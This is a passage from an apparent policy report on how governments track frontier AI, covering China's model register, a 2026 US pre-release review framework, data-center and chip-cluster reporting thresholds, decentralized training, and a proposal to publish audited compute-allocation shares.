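The 2023 measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and let its staff use it for years without filing. Later additions to the register cover new kinds of public service. According to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), the latest batch includes three services that run on phones and one designed for human-like interaction, a category that has had its own rules since July 2026.

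### The American order and its unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It calls for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", meaning organizations that get the models before the public does. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), a draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

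The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The threshold is classified too, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will be covered.

People briefed on the finished framework gave a somewhat different definition in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk, but that the last two conditions are not clearly defined. The state of the art keeps advancing, so if officials read the term literally, a model that matches last year's best would not qualify, even if last year's best was already dangerous.

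According to Fortune (2026), officials asked companies for models as close to launch-ready as possible, rather than early versions saved partway through training. Testing a nearly finished model gives the government a better picture of what customers will receive, but later than testing an early version would.

The White House presented the framework to selected companies in August and did not let them photograph it. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026), published in September, reports that the final copy had no process for public incident reporting. Semafor reports that people in the industry worry that companies left out of the briefings will not volunteer their models because they know too little about the process.

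Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government's list describes a seven-page framework dated July 31 and 28 messages telling AI laboratories which partners could have early access to a covered model. The messages run from June 25 to September 17, so officials began clearing partners about five weeks before the framework's date.

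The public cannot tell how many models the government has examined or what it found. The Commerce Department's testing body used to publish reports on leading models, but the administration reportedly told it to stop (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). It is also unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). This matters to the UK's AI Security Institute because it tests American models before release.

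De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some secrecy is necessary but argues that the government could publish the kinds of capability that lead to a review. Export rules for encryption have long worked this way, stating the key length at which controls apply while the government's assessment methods stay classified. De Mooy also wants yearly statistics on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided.

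### Two interventions in June 2026

The government intervened in two releases before the framework was finished. These cases show how officials used their influence that summer, but the framework may work differently.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of its more restricted Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). The company switched off both models for every customer.

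The order relied on export-control powers that the government had never used in this way. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the order was issued because someone had used a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, to find software flaws. It called the flaws minor and already known, and said other public models could find them too. The department first restored access to Mythos 5 for an undisclosed group of partners, then lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic began restoring access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

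In the weeks before Fable's launch, the US government joined British and private testers in trying to break the model's safeguards. Officials learned a good deal about the model from this early access, but it did not prevent a dispute over a technique they became aware of after release. Any single examination before launch will have this weakness, whoever conducts it, because millions of users try things that a few testers did not.

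On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It had shown officials its plans for the model and given them the partners' names. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organizations were approved, and nobody has published the criteria for choosing them.

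The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, which would make the system voluntary in name only. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also called it "de facto licensing". The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 without a formal order, but a company that fears a 90-minute shutdown has a strong reason to cooperate. That pressure can produce information quickly, but it is a poor basis for a reporting system because a developer that cannot see the criteria does not know what to report, and another administration could drop the practice without changing any law.

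### What a release trigger catches

Neither country's trigger depends on how a developer made its model. The distilled student in the earlier example would need no report in New York, but its developer would have to file before offering it as a public chatbot in China. The same would be true if training the model had taken a hundredth as much computation. China's rule covers even small models, since its register includes phone-based services whose models have to run on a handset.

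China's second procedure also covers some changes in the software around a model. A company that builds a public agent on a filed model may have to register the agent and display the model's name and filing number, even though the model's weights haven't changed. California requires nothing from such a company. The Chinese entry identifies the product and its underlying model, but doesn't show what the two can do together.

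The register is so broad that an official looking for the few most capable systems would have to search through 1,245 filed services. The published totals do not distinguish a leading laboratory's newest model from a small company's chatbot.

The American benchmark avoids this problem by measuring hacking ability directly. It could in principle cover a distilled or cheaply trained model that was good enough at hacking, and leave out a huge model that was not. The framework loses much of this advantage by excluding open models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two Chinese model families. An American company that distilled a strong hacking model and published the weights would also fall outside the framework, even though anyone could download the model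 and nobody could recall it.

### How late it fires

A model already has its capabilities by the time a company is ready to release it. In the earlier New York example, staff began using the model in July and the company put it on sale in December. Under the American framework, the government would get access no earlier than November, four months after the staff did, unless the company had planned an earlier release to partners or had asked for a ruling during development. China's rule would require the filing before the December launch, but not before staff began using the model.

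Reports triggered by a model's release come later than reports triggered by training plans, but they can be more informative because testers can run the finished model. Before training, a developer can report only the size of the planned run. A government that wants both early warning and a good description of the model needs one report before training and another at release.

### Restricted releases and the meaning of "release"

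Some AI companies now open access to their models in stages. Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April 2026, and by May both Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting their latest models to selected organizations so that those organizations could fix security flaws before the public got access, according to the think tank Third Way. Whether this limited access counts as a release depends on the reporting rule.

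| Rule | Event that counts | Selected outside organizations | Staff only |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2023 measures | Offering a service to the public | Probably not | No |
| US framework | Planned release to trusted partners, if the developer volunteers | Yes | No |
| California SB 53 | Making the model available to a third party | Yes, unless they mainly develop or evaluate it | Only through quarterly summaries |

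Mythos was a release under California's definition, because outside organizations used it to examine their own software. If its training had passed 10^26 operations, a transparency report was due when those organizations got access. A Chinese company that offered a similar model by invitation could argue that it was not serving the public and had nothing to file. The 2023 measures do not set a number of users above which a group of customers counts as "the public".

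Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is a less certain case. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its index on October 28, 2026, when only selected users had access (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Google had to report at once if any of those users were customers using the model for their own work, but not yet if all of them were testers, because California excludes evaluation. An outsider can't tell which applies from the words "limited preview" alone.

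The exclusion for outside testing is useful because requiring companies to publish before such testing would discourage it. But a company could describe early customers as evaluators and add more of them each week. The rule would be clearer if the duty to publish began when anyone outside the company first used the model for their own work, regardless of how many people had access or what the company called the program.

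### Whether companies now keep models inside for longer

Rules triggered by release make releasing a model more burdensome. Before launch, a company has few duties and can use the model as much as it likes. After launch, it may face publication, outside scrutiny and, since June 2026, the chance of a sudden shutdown. A company that earns a lot from using a model in its own research could reasonably decide to wait. The 30 days of government access also favor internal use, because the developer's staff can keep using the model while partners and customers cannot.

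Sales and competition, however, push companies to release their models. OpenAI wanted to put GPT-5.6 on general sale immediately, but the government held it back for 12 days. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of what the model could do to other people's software. OpenAI delayed GPT-4 for six months, long before any of these rules existed. None of these cases shows a company keeping a model in-house to avoid a report.

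The June directive was unusual because it also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the two models. Export controls can therefore restrict internal use that neither China's register nor the American framework covers. A company that expected more such orders would gain less by withholding a model from release, as long as officials knew it existed.

Better evidence would be easy to collect if release reports included the date on which staff first used the model for ordinary work, which none of the release-based rules requires. Officials could then see whether the gap between that date and release was growing.

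## Reporting data centers and chip clusters

The reporting triggers in force today depend on how much computation trained a model or on who can use it. President Biden's 2023 order also had a trigger that depended only on hardware. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster (a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one job) had to report its existence, location and computing power to the government, even if they trained no models on it.

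### The threshold of 10^20 operations per second

The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), set three conditions for a reportable cluster, to apply until the Commerce Department replaced them:

- Its machines stood in a single data center.
- Network links of more than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) connected them, directly or through other machines.
- Its theoretical peak speed was 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

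The speed relates to the order's threshold for models, 10^26 operations, by a simple division:

t = 10^26 / (10^20 × U)

Here t is the training time in seconds and U is the utilization. At 40% utilization, t is 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, so the clause covered clusters that could train a reportable model in about a month.

The number of chips this takes has fallen quickly, and it also depends on the precision of the arithmetic, which the order did not specify.

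| Chip | Arithmetic | Peak speed of one chip (FLOP/s) | Chips needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16-bit | 9.9 × 10^14 | 101,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 8-bit | 2.0 × 10^15 | 51,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 16-bit | 2.5 × 10^15 | 40,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 8-bit | 5.0 × 10^15 | 20,000 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, advertised speed | Probably 4-bit, with sparsity | 2.0 × 10^16 | 5,000 |

The B300 rows are calculated from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), which equates 58,300 of these chips with 147,000 H100s at 8-bit precision, and from the assumption that 16-bit work runs at half the 8-bit speed. The last row uses the 2,200 exaflops (2.2 × 10^21 operations per second) advertised for 110,000 chips, as reported in HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer*. Sparsity, a shortcut that lets a chip skip multiplications by zero, doubles the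 advertised speed, but most training does not use it.

An owner of 30,000 B300s could therefore have claimed that its cluster was too small to report by counting operations at 16-bit precision, even though the same chips exceed the threshold by 50% at 8-bit precision. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site in the world in September 2024 had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, which is 1% below the threshold of 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision. The computing capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since then.

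### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed permanent conditions in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data center, so several buildings with fast enough links between them would have counted as one cluster. It also raised the network speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s and excluded sparsity from the peak speed, but it still did not specify a numerical precision.

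Companies would have notified the bureau every quarter of any such cluster they were acquiring or planned to acquire within six months. A notice due on April 15, for example, would have covered plans up to October 15. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had to answer within 30 days. The bureau expected the thresholds for models and clusters to affect at most 15 companies, which together would spend about 5,000 hours a year complying.

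The bureau's required questions were about models: the security of training, the ownership of the weights, and the results of safety tests. They did not cover a cluster's location or speed, which the order required the department to collect, but the bureau could have added questions.

The proposal appears never to have become a final rule, and President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025. In 2026, the department drafted export rules that tied chip licenses to planned computing capacity, but it withdrew the draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Under those rules, the department would have learned about some large clusters abroad.

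### Why capacity is hard to hide

Reasoning training, distillation and internal deployment can each keep a model outside at least one current rule. All three still need chips that must be bought, housed, powered and cooled, so a reporting rule based on hardware does not have to be rewritten each time developers find a new way to use those chips.

A reporting rule for data centers can also apply very early, because large data centers take years to build and their owners have to tell local officials, utilities and investors about them long before the first training run. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 publicly announced projects above 100 megawatts (MW) since early 2021.

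Outsiders can check much of this without the owner's help. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared satellite images with company statements about sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, and found that the announcements did not always match the activity on the ground. Images cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer.

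### Estimating computing power from rooftop fans

Epoch AI tracks large AI data centers using satellite images, permits and company documents. Its *Methodology* explains how it estimates a site's operations per second from a photograph. AI chips produce so much heat that most sites need rows of cooling units outside the building or on its roof, and these units are large enough to count in satellite images.

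IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electrical capacity of the computing equipment alone. The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates each cooling unit's capacity from its type, size and fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google building in Omaha, it saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit document implied.

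The number of chips at a site is its IT power divided by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of server and network power. Multiplying that number by the speed of one chip gives the site's peak computing power. Epoch AI often has to infer the chip type from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

In September 2026, the largest operating AI data center was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI, with an estimated 946 MW of IT power. About 80% of these power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the true figure is probably between about 680 and 1,320 MW. By November, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a site in New Carlisle that Amazon built for Anthropic had overtaken it at 1,037 MW, although a 10% lead is well within the error.

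Some mistakes are larger. Epoch AI at first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet each can house tens of thousands of chips.

Power is also an imperfect guide to computing speed. The next table applies the 2023 threshold to some of Epoch AI's estimates from October and November 2026, at 8-bit precision. It treats each site as a single cluster. This may be wrong, because Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one data center whether or not a network connects them.

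| Site | IT power (MW) | H100 equivalents | Multiple of 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 20 |
| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 16 |
| Aiken (Meta) | 129 | 147,000 | 2.9 |
| Horinger (Huawei) | 170 | 81,000 | 1.6 |
| Wuhu (Huawei) | 197 | 53,000 | 1.05 |
| Ulanqab (Envision Galaxy) | 118 | 48,000 | 0.95 |

Abilene has less power than New Carlisle but more computing speed, because its chips are more efficient. On November 6, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Wuhu from 97,000 H100 equivalents to 53,000 after revising which chips it thought the site held, while its power estimate barely changed. The chip estimate fell from almost twice the threshold to just above it, and a further 5% cut would have put it below. An authority could use satellite images to decide which owners to question, but it would need the owner's chip count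 to apply a threshold.

Small sites are a bigger problem because Epoch AI and Uptime both concentrate on facilities above roughly 100 MW. At Aiken's rate of about 2.2 kilowatts per B300, the 20,000 chips needed for 10^20 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision require only about 44 MW. A cluster that meets the 2023 threshold can now be too small for the main public trackers to look for. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. It compares the sites it has found with estimates of total chip sales, so it can estimate how much capacity is missing but can't tell where that capacity is.

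### Records that exist for other reasons

Governments already collect a good deal of information about data centers for environmental and electricity planning. Air-quality permits are among the most useful records. American operators normally have to apply for one because their diesel backup generators pollute the air. The permit gives the number and size of the generators, and the application often includes blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. The generators' total capacity used to be a fair guide to a site's peak power, but the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup capacity.

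Grid operators also announce large new customers. In Texas, Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires new users of 75 MW or more, enough to power about 34,000 B300s, to disclose similar requests they have made elsewhere in the state. Such rules may miss the largest projects, since Uptime reports that the biggest proposals are multi-gigawatt AI campuses with plans for their own off-grid power. Campuses that burn gas still need air permits.

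The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive sets a much lower threshold, requiring yearly reports from data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power, enough for about 230 B300s. But the reports cover topics such as energy and water use, and the EU publishes them only in aggregate. An official could learn that a building uses 50 megawatts without learning whether it holds AI chips or ordinary web servers.

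A government could therefore build a register of AI capacity by adding questions about the number and type of AI chips, and about who uses them, to forms that operators already fill in.

### What the chips are doing, and for whom

At 40% of its 8-bit peak, Abilene could perform 10^26 operations in about 34 hours, or roughly 250 times in a year. Its register entry would be the same whether it did one large training run, did a hundred of them, or spent the year answering customers' questions. Serving customers may well be most of the work at many sites. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite company figures showing that inference took 60% of Google's machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021, and 65% of the energy for a Meta language model in 2022.

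The company using the chips often doesn't own them. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI owns. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) names Google DeepMind as the user of Google's Omaha site but marks the entry "speculative". Cloud contracts between AI companies and data-center owners are often secret, so a register of owners could list a developer's largest site under another company's name.

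Inference does not need a large cluster. Ten sites in different cities with 5,000 B300s each would together have two and a half times the threshold speed, but neither the 2023 clause nor the 2024 proposal would require reports on them unless fast links joined them. They could run as many AI agents as one reportable cluster of the same total size.

Better algorithms also reduce the computation that a given capability requires, by a factor of 2 to 6 each year according to estimates that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite. At that rate, if training a model takes a month on 20,000 B300s today, reaching the same capability in two years would take a month on about 560 to 5,000 of them. The 512 chips on which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero already amounted to about 1% of the 2023 threshold. A capacity register can still be used to identify the largest owners as methods change, but a fixed threshold for clusters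 goes out of date much as one for training compute does.

### Splitting a training run between sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes a large company training across several of its own data centers from a community training over the internet with no central control. The two cases pose very different problems for a register.

A company might split a training run across several sites because no single place can supply enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a 10-gigawatt run split across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, and predicts that companies will build multi-gigawatt sites before they split runs this way. The dozen sites would still average more than 800 MW each, so officials could easily find them.

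A company could avoid a threshold for single sites by splitting its chips among smaller sites. Two linked data centers at 9 × 10^19 FLOP/s each could together train a 10^26 FLOP model in about 16 days at 40% utilization, and neither would have been reportable under the 2023 clause. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* raised this problem in 2024, and the Commerce Department's proposal partly addressed it by counting linked sites together. Counting all the chips a company owns or rents would address it more fully.

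### Training over the internet

Ordinary home connections upload about 60 megabits per second, less than a thousandth of the speed in the 2023 clause. In normal training, chips share their updates after every step. Training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size this way over home connections would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Developers get around this by having the chips share much less data and share it much less often.

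The largest result so far is in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). Each participant trained its own copy of the model alone for 30 steps, then calculated how much the copy's parameters had changed. It divided those changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block, using two bits for each value and 12 for its position. A block therefore took 896 bits instead of the usual 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Participants saved the changes they left out and added them to later updates. For a model with 72 billion parameters, each update shrank from about 288 gigabytes to about 2.

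Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join. Eight of these chips have less than a two-thousandth of the computing capacity set by the 2023 cluster threshold. To keep out useless or malicious contributions, software tested whether contributions reduced the model's error. The next table compares this run with others, using the 6 × P × D formula for the totals.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Who took part |
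|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved members, up to 112 H100s |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved members |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained in an ordinary data center on almost twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%. Covenant-72B did somewhat worse than LLaMA-2-70B on several other tests. Its training compute was about a twentieth of the European threshold and a two-hundredth of the American one.

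*Agora* (2026) describes the 40-day Pluralis-8B run. That model was far smaller, but the project is harder to fit into a reporting rule. Each participant held only one part of the network, so nobody had the full weights. No one owned a cluster near any threshold, and it is unclear which participant would count as the developer.

In December 2025, Epoch AI judged that training over the internet was technically feasible at the scale of the best models but unlikely to catch up with them this decade. The largest such runs used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest ordinary runs. Their computation had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with five-fold for the leading companies, but Epoch AI doubted that volunteers and small firms could assemble enough chips. Using eight participants instead of one also reduces performance as much as cutting training compute 1.5-fold. By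 a simple extrapolation, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as one participant to get the same result.

That is reassuring about the most capable models, but a fixed threshold is much easier to reach because it doesn't move. If training runs over the internet grew 20-fold a year, they would pass 10^25 FLOP about a year after Covenant-72B and 10^26 within two years. Nothing published since March 2026 suggests that they are growing that fast, and Pluralis-8B was much smaller. But Epoch AI points to Folding@home, which simulated proteins on volunteers' computers. A network that matched its peak speed of 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s could perform 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, twice the European threshold, without a large data center.

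Reasoning training is even easier to spread out, because most of its computation goes into generating trial solutions, which machines can do separately. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way using more than 800 machines. The machines that generated solutions did four times as much computation as those that updated the weights. A company could keep a small cluster for the updates and rent scattered chips for the rest.

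### Identifying cloud customers

The most practical addition is to make cloud companies identify their large customers. Biden's order required the Commerce Department to propose such rules for foreign customers. An American cloud provider would have had to report the identity of any foreign customer that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model on a reportable cluster. Foreign resellers would also have had to verify their customers and keep records of their names, payment sources and internet addresses. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without a scheme like this, the US government cannot know how Chinese companies use the computing power they rent.

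This would partly fill the biggest gap in a capacity register, which is that it doesn't show who uses the chips. The order's version was too narrow because it left out American customers and anyone who rented chips only for inference. It would be simpler to have each large site list every customer that rents more than a certain share of its capacity.

Ansari considers identity checks easy for a single provider but hard across several, because each provider sees only its own part of a divided job. Ansari cites a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data. If every provider warned at 20%, a customer would need at least six providers, or several accounts under different names, to reach the threshold unnoticed. The checks would work better if providers had to identify the people who ultimately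 own each customer and report its chip-hours to one authority. Like billing records, the checks would still miss developers that own their data centers.

### Checking where chips are

Export controls restrict who may buy advanced chips, but Ansari points out that they provide no way to confirm where a chip goes after the sale, or to detect whether it was diverted through a third country. Location checks could help, using a trusted server that sends a chip a challenge only that chip can answer and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond or less, the chip must be within 100 kilometers of the server. Using several servers can narrow down the area.

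The delay gives only a maximum distance, and slow networks make that estimate less precise. The method also requires a secret key inside the chip that the owner cannot copy to another machine. In a register, the method would be most useful for the roughly half of world capacity that Epoch AI has not located, and inspectors would have a reason to ask about any chip that stopped responding. But verifying a chip's location would not reveal who is using it or what it is running.

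### Telling training from inference

Training and inference differ in how they use power and networks. A large training run draws high power steadily for weeks, and its chips exchange data constantly. Power use for inference rises and falls with customer demand, and the machines exchange less data. An official might therefore hope to recognize training from a power meter or network monitor, without seeing the data being processed.

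Power readings for a whole site are too coarse to identify a single training run. Training BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, or about 0.015% of the IT power at New Carlisle. Even a run that used most of a site's power could be hard to tell from climate simulation or other scientific computing. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms.

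Software with access to individual machines does better, with a reported accuracy of 95%, but most of its alarms could still be false if few jobs are AI training. Suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are AI training, and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would correctly flag 19 training jobs and wrongly flag 49 others, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false. That is acceptable if an alarm leads to a phone call, but not if it leads to a penalty.

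Newer training methods also make the traces of training less distinct. Monitors identify training less accurately when a customer spreads it over several providers. Methods for training over the internet remove much of the constant network traffic. In INTELLECT-1, for example, machines ran independently for about 38 minutes between exchanges. Reasoning training is mostly inference, so even a monitor that labeled every job correctly would classify most of the work that improved the model as serving customers.

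## The 2026 proposal to log all of a company's computation

An outside monitor would mistake most reasoning training for the work of serving customers, but the company running the chips knows which is which. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published on November 17, 2026, proposes that AI companies log every job their chips do, sort the jobs by purpose and regularly publish the share of computation that went into making AI more capable. A third-party auditor would then check the figures.

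The report would be due on a fixed schedule, perhaps every two weeks, so it would not need a compute threshold or a product launch to trigger it.

### What the company records

Every entry in the log gives the type of chip, the time the job ran and the number of chip-hours it took. The other details depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Person or account | Other details in the log |
|---|---|---|
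| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets; any agent that started the job; any jobs or agents the job started |
| Serving customers | The customer's access key or login | Model, tokens and transcript; whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal inference | The access key | Model, tokens and transcript; whether the output feeds into training; any research jobs it launched |
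| Monitoring | The owner | Model, tokens and transcript; the work it monitors |

The log has no transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid the company from keeping their data. The links between jobs matter most when AI agents do research. If a coding agent starts a training experiment, the log links the experiment to the agent, so an auditor can follow the work even if no employee asked for that experiment.

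At least one developer already produces a simpler version of these figures. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies measure three things, including compute allocation, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations check such figures, with access similar to its internal risk-assessment teams'.

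### From chip-hours to a published percentage

New chips do more computation per hour than old ones, so the company first converts all its chip-hours to one unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. Epoch AI estimates that one B300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

AI software and human reviewers then sort the jobs. Capability research covers experimenting on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and running any internal inference that supports this work. Research that helps both safety and capability counts as capability research. The company also estimates its idle computation, including spare chips, downtime and new machines not yet in use.

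Suppose a small company has about 1,500 H100s and 600 B300s. Over two weeks, the H100s provide roughly 500,000 chip-hours and the B300s roughly 200,000, which together are equivalent to a million H100 hours.

| Job | Chip-hours | H100 hours | Share | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for a new model | 120,000 (B300) | 300,000 | 30% | Capability research |
| Writing synthetic training data | 100,000 (H100) | 100,000 | 10% | Capability research |
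| Researchers' coding agents | 20,000 (B300) | 50,000 | 5% | Capability research |
| Answering customers | 200,000 (H100) and 40,000 (B300) | 300,000 | 30% | Customers |
| Answering customers, with the conversations later used in training | 50,000 (H100) | 50,000 | 5% | Customers, trained on |
| Checking requests for misuse | 50,000 (H100) | 50,000 | 5% | Safeguards |
| Safety research | 20,000 (B300) | 50,000 | 5% | Other research |
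| Idle chips | 100,000 (H100) | 100,000 | 10% | Idle |

Capability research takes 45% of the computation. The customer conversations that the company trains on add another 5%, for a published total of 50%. If the company had added up chip-hours without converting them, the total would have been 41%, because most of the research runs on its newest chips. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their conversion ratios.

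In Dean and Larsen's example, capability research accounts for 64%, customers 19%, idle chips 7%, and safeguards and other research 4% each. The remaining 2% is customer use that feeds into training, which brings the capability total to 66%.

Along with the split, the company would publish its method, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimated error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects it had classified as something other than capability research. The company would select these at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

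### Why the training method matters less

Much of the work in the earlier cases counted little or not at all toward compute thresholds, but a company-wide log would record the chip-hours used for all of it. For example, the reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek's R1-Zero would appear as 101,000 chip-hours of capability research. Reasoning training also counts for more when measured in hours instead of operations, because it involves generating text, and chips do fewer operations per hour when they generate text.

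The proposed log would also count the computation used to generate private synthetic data, whereas the American state laws leave inference out of their totals. It would include failed experiments, which the EU excludes. If a company gave a model a long time to think and trained a successor on the answers, the log would count both steps in every round. It would also have included OpenAI's unreleased prototype from the day OpenAI started training it.

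The coverage is weaker for capability that comes from outside the company. If Alibaba distilled from Claude, as Anthropic alleges, Anthropic's log would list the computation that produced Claude's answers under customers, and Alibaba's log would include only the training that followed.

### What a percentage cannot tell an official

The published split shows how much computation a company uses for each activity, but not what that work achieves. Two companies could each report 50% even if one had found a training method that would make its next model far better. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) treats measuring capability as a separate task that some plans for slowing AI require and all would benefit from.

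Sometimes an important job is too small to stand out in a log. A company with as many chips as OpenAI's Abilene site has about 340 million H100 hours available in two weeks, and R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would be 0.03% of that. The experiments that lead to such a method take more computation, but they look like any other research. A better scaffold may take almost no computation. For example, switching to Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard, but the switch would barely have shown up in a log.

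A percentage also doesn't show the size of the total. If the company in the example doubled its chips and kept the same split, it would do twice as much capability research and publish the same 50%. Percentages alone might also not have shown the growth in OpenAI's research computation between 2024 and 2025. Dean and Larsen's list of contents does not explicitly include total chip-hours. Including the total would be easy, since the company needs it to calculate the split.

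### Deciding what counts as capability research

Dean and Larsen admit that a precise definition is hard to give, but they say the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't do much capability research by labeling it as something else.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a definition. Cutting the computation it covers should slow AI progress substantially, the cut should still work if companies relabel their work to avoid it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition. Counting everything an AI company does as capability research would meet all three requirements, but Westover and Sheffield want a narrower definition so that companies can still use computation for safety research and for customers. They would rather count some harmless work than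 miss work that speeds up progress. If their definition proves too hard to apply, they suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety research and narrow product development.

This preference makes sense for a limit on research, but it distorts a report meant to inform people. A study of why a model deceives its users might also help the company train a better model, and Dean and Larsen's rule would count all of it as capability research. A company that did a lot of this work would appear to neglect safety. Reporting mixed research as a separate category would be more accurate, and a regulator that wanted to limit capability research could still add the mixed and capability categories together.

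Westover and Sheffield also think it doesn't matter how a definition treats activities that use very little computation. That is reasonable when the aim is to slow a whole company, because small jobs add little to its total. But this approach fits R1-Zero poorly, because a job that small changed what DeepSeek's model could do.

### Where the figures could go wrong

According to Lifland, an auditor has to establish both that the computation it can see matches the published split and that the company isn't using other computation it can't see. Satellite images and power records might help detect hidden capacity, but they are too imprecise to find a small amount of it.

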